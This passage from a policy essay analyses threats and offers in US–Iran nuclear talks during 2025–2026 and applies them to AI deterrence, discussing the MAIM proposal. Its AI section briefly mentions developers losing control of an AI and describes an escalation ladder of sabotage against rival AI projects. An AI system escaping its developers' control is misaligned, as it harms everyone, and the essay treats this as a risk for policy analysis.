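Coercers also tend to use threats and offers together. *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* argues that negotiators need both rewards and punishments, with military force in the background. If that is right, asking which works better can mislead, because a concession credited to a reward may also have depended on sanctions. Reardon argues that threats were unnecessary in North Korea because North Korea's terms hardly changed between 1992 and 1994, but Washington was also applying pressure in those years.

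The order of events is only weak evidence of cause. Petrovics compares a policy in one year with a country's facilities in the next, but a government may sign a cooperation agreement because it has already decided to give up its weapons work. Comparing a government's behavior before and after an offer is often more informative, but other things may have changed too, as they did in Iran between 2012 and 2013.

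## Iran, 2025–2026: offers made between air strikes

In June 2026, the United States promised to let Iran sell its oil immediately and to help arrange at least $300 billion for rebuilding the country. The 2015 deal contained nothing on that scale. But the new offer came after two attacks on Iran during negotiations, the second of which killed Khamenei. The two governments also promised not to use force against each other, yet American forces struck Iran again within about two weeks.

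### A letter with a 60-day limit

Trump wrote to Khamenei in March 2025 to propose nuclear talks and gave Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. According to an Emirati political scientist, the terms required Iran to dismantle its nuclear program, stop enriching uranium and end its support for armed groups in the region. The United States would then lift sanctions and restore normal relations. If Iran refused to negotiate, it would face military strikes. Khamenei reportedly resisted until his advisers warned him that war and a worsening economy could bring down the government.

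The threat may therefore have brought Iran to the talks, but it did not win the main concession. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, began negotiating through Omani mediators on April 12. By late May the two sides had met five times and still disagreed about enrichment, according to the news outlet Iran International.

Iran's opening plan, as an Iranian outlet reported it, resembled the interim deal of 2013. Iran would temporarily lower its enrichment to 3.67 percent, and the United States would let it sell oil and use some of its frozen money. Larger trades, such as wider inspections for further sanctions relief, would come only after that.

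The negotiators also discussed a fuel consortium, in which Iran and Arab neighbors such as Saudi Arabia would jointly own an enrichment plant and share its output. The partners' staff would make cheating harder to hide. The arrangement would have let Iran say that it was still enriching, and let the United States say that Iran no longer had an enrichment program of its own. But Washington wanted the plant outside Iran, and Iran insisted that it be on Iranian soil.

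Iran also tried to give American companies a stake in a deal. It wanted at least 19 more power reactors and suggested that American firms could help build them, though Araghchi never gave the speech meant to announce the idea. Firms with contracts in Iran would have had a reason to lobby against new sanctions. Boeing had signed a contract after the 2015 deal, but one undelivered order was not enough to stop Trump from withdrawing from the deal.

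### The June 2025 strikes

In late May, the United States sent Iran a proposal, and an American official said that if the Iranians did not accept its terms, "it's not going to be a good day" for them. The same week, Trump warned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, not to do anything that could undermine the talks.

The 60 days, counted from the first meeting, had just run out when Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next planned round of talks in Oman. It bombed nuclear sites and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran pulled out of the talks but sent messages through Arab governments that it was ready to make nuclear concessions as part of an end to the fighting, according to reports collected by Israel Hayom (2025). On June 22, American bombers hit Iran's main nuclear sites.

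Strictly speaking, the United States had not broken an assurance, because Iran had not met the American demand. Carrying out a threat after a deadline can make the next threat more believable. But Iran was still negotiating, and it learned that negotiating gave it no protection. It could conclude either that Trump had failed to restrain Israel or that he had used the talks as cover. Either conclusion would make later American promises harder to believe.

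After the strikes, American officials reportedly considered asking Gulf states to finance civil reactors in Iran, at a cost of $20 billion to $30 billion. Trump denied it, and no formal offer followed.

### Free reactor fuel in Geneva

Talks resumed in February 2026. UN sanctions had returned the previous September, the Iranian government had just faced mass protests, and the United States was assembling its largest force in the Middle East in decades. According to the German broadcaster DW, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that meaningful talks would have to cover Iran's missiles, its support for terrorist groups and its treatment of its own people. Witkoff later said that the administration had deliberately left missiles and armed groups for Iran's neighbors to negotiate. Iran therefore heard both a narrow demand and a broad one that extended to how it governed.

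On February 26, Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, met Araghchi in Geneva. The American demands in the table come from FDD's *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026). Iran's proposal comes from *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026), for which officials described it to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association.

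| Subject | American demand or offer | Iranian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | None, with no end date | A pause of several years, then enrichment up to 20 percent |
| Equipment | Dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Up to 30 cascades of the advanced IR-6 centrifuge |
| Existing uranium | Deliver it to the United States | Dilute the 60 percent uranium and keep no stock of enriched gas |
| Reactor fuel | Free fuel for research reactors | Fuel made in Iran |

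Witkoff saw the offer of free fuel as a test. Iran said it needed enriched uranium for research reactors, including an old American-supplied one in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. He reasoned that if this was true, Iran would take the fuel and give up enrichment. The Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity" and said they had a right to enrich. Witkoff concluded that "all they really wanted to do was enrich."

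The offer of free fuel tests Iran's intentions only if Iran expected the fuel to arrive. A country that wants isotopes but expects the supplier to cut it off may refuse the offer, just as a country that wants a bomb would. Davenport notes that Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it and had bombed Iran during the last set of talks. Supplying American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could have blocked, and there is no sign that Witkoff explained how he would get one.

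The mediator, Omani foreign minister Badr al-Busaidi, said the session had made "substantial progress," and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on March 2. Trump told reporters he was "not happy" with the way Iran was negotiating. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

### Who was to blame for the failure in Geneva

The American explanation is that Iran was protecting its route to a bomb. Witkoff pointed out that 20 percent enrichment was more than five times the limit in the 2015 deal. Andrea Stricker of FDD, which favors pressure on Iran, added that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, and that Iran could import its isotopes.

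A rough calculation supports their worry. If each cascade held 170 centrifuges and each centrifuge did 5 units of enrichment work a year, 30 cascades would do about 25,500 units a year. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units, so Iran could have made it in about ten weeks, compared with nearly eleven months under the 2015 limits. Iran's promise to keep no enriched gas would not have lengthened the ten weeks, because the calculation already assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. The proposed pause would only have delayed this problem by several years.

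Davenport agrees that the proposal was too loose, but blames the American side for the breakdown. In her account, Witkoff misunderstood what he was offered. He told reporters that Iran had secretly stockpiled seven or eight years' worth of fuel at the Tehran reactor to bring it toward weapons grade, but the IAEA had recorded this fuel in public reports. It amounted to 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which contains about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the 22.5 kilograms in a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material. Iran already had far more dangerous material elsewhere.

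She also thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the session ended. She cannot prove this, but on the day of the talks FDD's Edmund Fitton-Brown, who blamed Iran, wrote that it was hard to imagine any outcome except a sudden American strike while negotiations were "ostensibly continuing."

The two accounts are compatible. Iran's offer was inadequate, but it was an opening offer, and the United States attacked before finding out what Iran would accept next. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said afterward that the two sides had been far apart and that "maybe" a deal was possible. There was time for the meeting on March 2. Trump defended the timing of the attack by saying that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, but Grossi had seen no organized weapons program, and Trump's intelligence director told Congress that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment plants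 since the 2025 strikes.

The opening strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Ali Larijani, a security official involved in the negotiations, also died in the war. The Iranian government had wondered whether the United States wanted to change Iran's policy or remove its leaders, and it now had strong evidence for the second when considering later offers.

### From the Strait of Hormuz to Islamabad

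Iran responded by attacking American bases and Gulf states and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. In Geneva, Iran could offer only nuclear limits, but now it could also offer to let ships through. This concession required little sacrifice from Iran, and the United States wanted it quickly.

In late March, Washington sent Iran a 15-point plan that offered sanctions relief and called for an end to the nuclear program and limits on missiles. Iran rejected it and asked for war reparations and guarantees against further American and Israeli attacks. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on April 8. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance led an American team to talks in Islamabad. The talks failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

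The offers then moved closer together. In May, Iran said it would send some of its highly enriched uranium to a third country but would not dismantle its facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the end of the month, the draft under discussion was likely to include a nonaggression pact between Iran and the United States. North Korea and Libya had both asked for such a pact in 2003, and neither had received one.

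Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the agreement on June 17. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, said he had given permission despite having a "different view" of what it should contain.

### What the memorandum promised

The agreement has 14 short paragraphs, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). In the first, the United States and Iran "and their allies in the current war" declare a permanent end to military operations, including in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iran-backed group Hezbollah. The two countries also promise not to attack each other or threaten to do so.

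The 2015 deal had no such pledge. The new pledge was reciprocal, had no end date, and covered conventional as well as nuclear attack. But the most important nuclear questions were still open, and the United States had now promised not to use the threat it had been relying on to try to settle them. Trump soon threatened to resume the attacks if Iran did not agree to a final deal, which appeared to breach the paragraph he had just signed.

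Other American promises differed in when Iran would receive them.

| Paragraph | American promise | When it was due | How Washington could withdraw or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | End the naval blockade | Starting at signing, finished within 30 days | Keep or restore the blockade |
| 9 | Impose no new sanctions and send no more forces | At signing, until a final deal | Impose or send them |
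| 10 | Issue waivers for oil exports and related banking, insurance and shipping | At signing | Revoke the waivers |
| 11 | Make frozen Iranian funds usable | Once the two sides agreed on procedures | Refuse the necessary licenses |
| 6 | Develop a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion with regional partners | In the final deal | Make no final deal |
| 7 | End all US and UN sanctions | On a schedule set in the final deal | Make no final deal |
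| 4 | Remove American forces from Iran's vicinity | Within 30 days after the final deal | Make no final deal |

The money from oil Iran had already sold was the only immediate benefit that Washington could not take back. Before the signing, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the memorandum would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The $300 billion was the least certain benefit, because the text commits the United States to develop a plan and permit the payments without specifying who would pay.

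Iran's immediate commitments were also easy to reverse. It would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and would leave its nuclear program as it was. It repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The final deal was to settle the future of enrichment. Trump had suggested in an interview that he could accept a 15-year suspension, but Iran wanted a shorter one.

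### Why diluting the uranium was not enough

Under paragraph 8, Iran would at least "down-blend" its existing enriched uranium at home, with IAEA supervision. Down-blending means mixing the uranium with less enriched uranium to lower the concentration of uranium-235. The United States still wanted the diluted material shipped abroad, but Iran wanted to keep it.

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Diluting all of it with natural uranium to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal, would produce about 8,800 kilograms, more than 40 times as much as that deal allowed Iran to keep. Iran would lose its shortest route to a bomb, but with so much reactor-grade uranium it would need only about a quarter of the enrichment work required to make one from natural uranium.

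Iran would also need working centrifuges to re-enrich diluted uranium. The strikes had wrecked its known enrichment plants, but the IAEA could not account for all of its centrifuges. Dilution would therefore have delayed Iran considerably if inspectors could find any that remained, and less if they could not.

### The order fixed by paragraph 13

Under paragraph 13, the two sides would start negotiating the final deal, including the nuclear program, only after they had begun to carry out paragraphs 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11, and only while they continued to do so. Those paragraphs covered the end of the fighting, the blockade, safe passage for ships, the oil waivers and the frozen funds.

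Libya had disarmed first and received most of its rewards later. The memorandum reversed that order, which suited Iran because it had been attacked twice during talks. Iran could check whether its oil was being shipped before it discussed its uranium. Critics in both American parties objected to giving Iran relief up front in exchange for vague nuclear commitments.

The paragraph also tied the nuclear talks to other issues, so a drone attack on a ship, an Israeli raid in Lebanon or a delay in releasing money could each give one side grounds to stop negotiating about uranium. The memorandum had no working procedure for deciding who had broken it. Paragraph 12 promised a mechanism to monitor compliance, but the two governments were still setting up its working groups when the truce began to fail.

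The role of Congress was also uncertain. The law firm Steptoe noted that the 2015 act requiring presidents to submit nuclear agreements with Iran to Congress for review might apply, which could have restricted some sanctions relief. A binding Security Council resolution was also to endorse the final deal, but this had the same weakness as in 2022 because the United States could veto the resolution's enforcement.

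### The oil license

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, carried out the promise about oil by issuing General License X, dated June 21. It announced the license the next day in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026). In *OFAC's General License X and the easing of Iran energy sanctions*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs called the license the first substantive relief for Iran's energy sector since 2016.

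The license went further than the 2015 deal in letting buyers pay in dollars and allowing some Iranian oil into the United States. European firms trading under the earlier deal had to avoid the American financial system. But paragraph 10 had promised waivers "until the termination of sanctions," and the license was due to expire on August 21. That gave traders enough time to buy a cargo but was too short to justify repairing an oil field.

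The license authorizing the sale of Iranian oil lasted 16 days. On July 7, the British military said that projectiles had hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Hours later, the Treasury revoked the license, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). The revocation, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), prohibited new purchases and loading from that day and gave companies until July 17 to finish existing business. Any payment owed to a sanctioned Iranian had to go into a blocked account in the United States.

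Companies had ten days to withdraw. In 2022, negotiators had thought even the usual 90 to 180 days too short to attract investors. Quick revocation gave Washington leverage because it could respond to an attack on shipping without anyone else's consent. But it also confirmed Iran's long-standing argument that relief is worth little if one American official can end it with a signature.

### How the memorandum broke down

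The trouble began before the license ended. The following account of the main events draws largely on Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) and her *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 14 | Pakistan announces the deal. Netanyahu says that Israeli troops will stay in southern Lebanon as long as necessary |
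| June 17 | Trump and Pezeshkian sign |
| June 21–22 | First round of talks, in Switzerland |
| Late June | Washington blames Iran for drone attacks on two ships and strikes Iran |
| June 30–July 1 | Second round, in Doha, with little on nuclear issues |
| July 7 | Three tankers are hit. The United States revokes the oil license and strikes Iran again |
| July 21 | Trump threatens to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz |
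| August 17 | The 60 days for a final deal run out, and the two sides do not extend them |
| August 18 | Trump says that the blockade "remains in full force and effect" |
| August 19 | Trump announces "Economic Warfare" and threatens countries that do business with Iran |

In *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal* (2026), Barak Ravid of Axios blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards, writing that they resumed attacking ships after the talks in Switzerland ended with an Iranian commitment to invite inspectors back. At the time, an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied any plan to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Davenport holds that both countries violated the ceasefire.

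The ship attacks best explain the timing of both rounds of American strikes and the loss of the license, which followed them closely. Iran was trying to turn the closure of the strait into lasting control over it. It wanted ships to coordinate their passage with Tehran and, later, to pay for services. The memorandum left room for this dispute because it committed Iran only to its best efforts and postponed deciding who would administer the strait.

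Washington also gave Iran reason to doubt that its aims were limited. On August 14, Trump wrote that once the United States had finished defeating Iran, he would declare the strait American territory. This may have been bluster, but the June agreement had contained nothing like it, and the statement fits Schelling's worry about the second mile.

The two governments had made a promise about the use of force so that they could negotiate about uranium, but they then fought over shipping. The nuclear program played almost no part in the breakdown. Davenport found no sign by September that Iran was making a concerted effort to rebuild the program. The threat to bomb Pickaxe Mountain followed a press report that Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges there, but the move would have happened after the 2025 war, long before the memorandum.

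### A promise about Israel

The memorandum was worded to cover each side's allies, but Israel did not sign it, and Netanyahu said it did not bind his country. He still demanded that Iran give up its whole nuclear program. Iran had reason to take his statements seriously because Israel had attacked it in June 2025, about two weeks after Trump warned Israel not to disrupt the talks.

American officials doubted they could hold Israel back. According to a New York Times report summarized in Ynet's *US feared Israel would kill Iran negotiators during peace talks* (2026), they suspected Israel might restart the war by killing Araghchi or Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament.

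In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran instead wanted an explicit assurance that Israel would not attack it after a deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*. A senior Middle Eastern official involved in the mediation said that Iran had been close to a nuclear compromise in its talks with Vance earlier in the year but would need this assurance. This is one anonymous official's account, and mediators have an interest in saying a deal is within reach, but it fits Iran's demand in March for guarantees against both countries.

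The earlier model shows why an American promise might not be enough. Suppose Iran sees a 0.8 chance of attack if it refuses a deal, and a 0.45 chance that Israel will attack on its own if it complies. Even if Iran completely believes the American promise, complying lowers the chance of attack by only 0.35, which is worth 35 in the model. The program is worth 40, so Iran refuses unless it also expects a reward worth more than 5. An Israeli attack without American help might do less damage, which would make compliance more acceptable.

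Pauly advises coercers to restrain allies who might punish a target after it complies. The United States could do this by refusing to supply Israel with weapons for an attack or to help defend it against retaliation. Such a refusal would have hurt Trump politically at home, and for that reason could have been convincing. By late September, nobody had announced an Israeli guarantee, and The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL ATTACK GUARANTEE* (2026) described Washington's ability to provide one as an unresolved obstacle.

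Besides its concerns about security, Iran was holding out because it was confident it could survive a long blockade or another bombing campaign, other officials told the Journal. Umer Karim, a researcher on Gulf security, said each side would now read a concession as weakness. If so, an offer meant to reassure could mainly encourage the other side to wait for more.

### Smaller steps, still refused

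In September, Iran sent Washington seven conditions for talks, including an end to the war and the blockade, according to Israel National News' *Iran sets seven conditions for talks with US* (2026). Araghchi then proposed at the United Nations that Iran reopen the strait if the United States released its frozen assets, lifted the sanctions on its oil and ended the blockade. Iran was supposed to have received most of these benefits in June. The American ambassador to the UN called the plan "cynical," according to Al-Monitor's *Washington denounces Iran's truce proposal as 'cynical'* (2026).

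Qatar tried to reduce the trust that a deal required. Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026) reported that in late October Qatar proposed a seven-day schedule with steps for each side every day. If one government failed to act one day, the other would have lost only what it had done since the day before. The interim deal of 2013 had worked on the same principle over six months.

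By then the American side had a political reason to settle. Republicans had lost heavily in the November elections. Vance, who blamed the war for the losses, was taking part in the indirect talks and had written to the secretary of Iran's national security council to propose direct negotiations. Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met its seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Rubio called some of Iran's conditions "outrageous and ridiculous." Iran's spokesman asked whether it was unreasonable to want sanctions and the blockade lifted before negotiations, according to Reuters' *Iran defends two-day proposal for peace talks after US rejects conditions* (2026).

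The latest Qatari draft, described in Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), is narrower. The United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would let IAEA inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement it had made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objects to the arrangement with Oman.

On December 3, Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to coordinate what they would tell Iran. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran insisted on preconditions. The two countries were still exchanging occasional strikes, and the blockade continued. "There is no trust," Araghchi said that weekend, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

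### A different offer to Saudi Arabia

In July 2026, the United States revoked Iran's oil license and reached a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium. The United States had been stricter with the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment in the two countries' 2009 agreement. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had said in 2018 that his country would seek a nuclear bomb if Iran built one.

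Washington can defend treating the two countries differently. Iran had built enrichment plants in secret and enriched uranium to near weapons grade, while Saudi Arabia had no enrichment program and would start one, if at all, under an agreement with the United States.

But the Saudi agreement makes it harder for Washington to present zero enrichment as a rule about dangerous technology. Iranian leaders could reasonably infer that Washington objected to their government as much as to their centrifuges, in which case giving up the centrifuges would not end the dispute. Witkoff had also treated Iran's wish to enrich uranium rather than import fuel as evidence that it wanted a weapon, and the same reasoning would apply to Saudi Arabia.

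## AI, 2025–2026: threats against AI projects and proposals to share benefits

A government that fears a rival's AI could threaten to stop it by force, as governments have done with nuclear programs. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected a standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the threat in detail but says little about what a state might offer along with it. Researchers who have studied how states could share AI's benefits have mostly not considered pairing that offer with a military threat.

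### What MAIM is meant to deter

MAIM is meant to deter any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect such an attempt to rely on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and design their own successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a small lead could become a very large one.

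A rival would have two reasons to fear a leading state's AI project. If the project succeeded, the leading state might learn to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers or to shoot down incoming missiles, and its rivals could no longer rely on their nuclear weapons to deter it. If the developers lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger, including their own.

The danger of losing control of an AI has no close parallel in the nuclear cases. With Iran, the United States feared what the government might choose to do with enriched uranium. In a race for superintelligence, a state could convince its rival that its aims were limited and still leave the rival afraid of an accident.

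The paper describes a series of escalating responses. A state would start by spying on the project and could go on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The paper calls strikes on data centers probably unnecessary, because cheaper and quieter methods should work. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment program, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

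MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives that governments already have, and deny advocating attacks. But they also recommend that states prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last recommendation follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

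### The assurance in MAIM, and the phrase about benefits

Schelling argued that a threat needs a matching promise. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the promise is that a state will leave a rival's ordinary AI services alone if the rival does not make a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, asks governments to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that merely serve consumers, and suggests inspections so that they do not have to rely on spying.

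Inspections would make the demand harder to meet. A state can comply with a deterrent threat by not starting a recursion. But the paper also says that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which is compellence. The target would have to open its most valuable facilities to the government threatening to sabotage them. The paper proposes a solution it calls speculative, in which AI systems would examine the code on-site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model.

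The paper raises the idea of sharing benefits with other states in its conclusion. It suggests that relations between the great powers might improve after the standoff has held for some time and AI has made many countries richer. The powers could then supervise a slow recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and with "negotiated benefit-sharing". The conclusion does not specify who would negotiate, what they would share or when anyone would receive it.

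The paper therefore presents benefit sharing as part of the hoped-for settlement, not as a reward for giving in to a threat. It is more specific about sharing wealth within a country, suggesting a tax on AI services with rebates to the public, or giving each citizen control over a portion of computing power.

### Three objections and a reply

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Khoja, a researcher at the same nonprofit, had helped with the original paper.

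Some critics said the trigger for an attack was unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does have one, a recursion in which a huge fleet of AIs builds the next generation without human help. They also argued that a threat can work without an exact trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

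This is a reasonable defense of the threat, but vagueness damages the assurance more. A state can stay well clear of an uncertain line if crossing it gains little, as with attacking the American power grid, but this is harder in AI research, where companies automate their work step by step and every step is valuable. If a government does not know how much automation its rival will tolerate, it may expect sabotage even after it has held back, which means a higher q in the earlier model. Hendrycks and Khoja think continuing talks between governments could make the line clearer over time.

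The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that states cannot easily observe a rival's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. Iran's breakout time under the 2015 nuclear deal was at least a year, but that deal relied on inspectors who could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. Nobody has comparable experience measuring how far a rival has automated its research.

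Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM reduces the danger by encouraging governments to talk, inspect and escalate in steps. That is a fair answer if states adopt the whole proposal. But if they only build up their cyber weapons, which they can do without any agreement, the proposal could make an early attack more likely.

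Three months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison looks less encouraging now, because a second war followed in 2026 and Iran's uranium is still in dispute. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

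### When sabotage is too weak a threat

Rehman and his colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state would lose its AI project whether it obeyed or defied the threat, and so might as well defy it.

The earlier model, with one change, illustrates this argument. Suppose the project is again worth 40, sabotage destroys it but does no other harm, and the target expects to be safe if it stops. If the chance of sabotage is 0.8, racing is worth 8 on average (0.2 × 40) and stopping is worth nothing, so the target races.

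The coercer could change this result by threatening further harm or by offering a reward for stopping. The further harm would have to be a loss of more than 10 to the target, since 0.8 × 10 = 8. Such a threat is at the top of the paper's ladder, where states threaten more than the AI project and the danger of a wider war is greatest. The target would have to value the reward at more than 8, or at more than 40 without any threat.

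So a threat limited to sabotage may need an offer alongside it, but if the target believes the threat, the offer can be much smaller than the value of the project. If the target thought the chance of sabotage was only 0.3, it would want an offer worth more than 28. If it expected superintelligence to determine whether it survived, it might value the project so highly that no realistic offer would be enough.

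Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. They add that if it refused all inspection and fortified its data centers, other states would at least know it was determined to race. Their reply does not propose rewards.

### Promises about superintelligence

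Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would resort to sabotage because they "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Russia, for example, would not be reassured, they say, by American promises to use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and governments have sometimes relied on promises from much stronger states, as Libya did in 2003. But the claim is important to their case, because rivals would have less reason to sabotage a leading state that could reassure them. A government that does not believe a promise to use superintelligence peacefully is also unlikely to trust a promise to share the profits.

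In this example, Russia doubts the promise of the state under threat, whereas in the nuclear cases the main doubts were about the promises of the state making the threat. MAIM covers both possibilities, which lead to quite different bargains.

### A threat from the leader and a threat from the follower

Suppose first that the United States leads in AI and threatens to sabotage a Chinese project that is catching up. The United States could also offer to let China use American AI if the project stops. This resembles the bargain with North Korea, in which the stronger state both made the threat and promised the reactors.

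Now suppose that China, still behind, threatens to sabotage an American project that is about to extend its lead, and the United States offers China a share of the benefits to prevent the attack. In the terms of the earlier sections, this offer would be a concession rather than an inducement, because the same benefits would now go from the target of the threat to the state making it.

| | The leader threatens the follower | The follower threatens the leader |
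|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop the project or keep it below a limit | Slow the project, open it to inspection or share control |
| What the leader can offer | Use of its models, chips, income from AI | The same, along with limits on its own project |
| What the follower can offer | Restraint and inspections | An end to the threat, and restraint in its own program |
| What the follower has to believe | The leader will deliver and will not attack or dominate it later | The leader will still share after it has superintelligence |
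| What the leader has to believe | The follower has no secret project | The follower will not threaten again and ask for more |

When a follower threatens to sabotage a leader's AI project, the leader has to worry that making concessions once will teach the follower that threats work. The follower has less to offer than the leader, but it can make the leader safer by accepting inspections itself, and it may control materials or markets that the leader wants.

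The nuclear record is a better guide to the first situation. The closest nuclear precedent for the second is Iran's suggestion in 2025 that American companies could help build its reactors, an offer from the target to the coercer. But Iran was the weaker state and was not about to overtake the United States.

Most of the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns the second situation. Its main example is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound, which China could see by satellite and would act against before it was finished. But both situations could exist at once. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. With a gap that small, each government might think it was falling behind. Washington could then see an offer of AI access as a reward for Chinese restraint,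 while Beijing saw it as something the United States owed China for leaving an American project alone.

### What states could share

AI benefit sharing means giving other states AI services, computing power, models or income from AI. Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, surveyed the possibilities in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). They divide them into three forms:

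- Resources for building and running AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers.
- Access to finished AI systems, for example free or cheap use of a model over the internet.
- A share of the money that companies earn from AI.

Dennis and her colleagues focus mainly on economic development and on helping poorer countries make their own technological choices. They also discuss geopolitical motives, such as strengthening partnerships, but do not pair the benefits with a threat of force.

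The three forms differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A company can cut off a user of its online model in seconds, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once another government has a copy. Chips fall in between. A buyer normally keeps control of them, but *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that report their location and need regular authorization from the supplier to keep working. These features are meant to stop smuggling to terrorists and rogue states. They could also make a larger export to a rival less risky, though the rival would then depend on the seller, much as a country with a reactor but no enrichment plant depends on foreign fuel.

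### Atoms for Peace as a model

Some proposals for sharing AI copy the nuclear bargain, in which countries receive civil technology in return for accepting safeguards. President Dwight Eisenhower set out an early version in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Countries would get help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and an international agency would oversee the nuclear material. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the United States helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later built on this exchange.

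From the start, the help offered in the exchange could itself bring a country closer to a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe applied the idea to AI. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits widely, and work together to keep nonmembers from undercutting them. The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could use export controls to make membership attractive. O'Keefe would put economic pressure on nonmembers, but he does not propose bombing their data centers.

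Robert Trager and colleagues had suggested a more formal arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), modeled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and banking. An international organization would certify countries whose oversight of AI met its standards. Members could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries and refuse to buy goods made with those countries' AI. A government would therefore accept outside scrutiny to keep its access to chips and markets, so the penalty for refusing is again a loss of trade.

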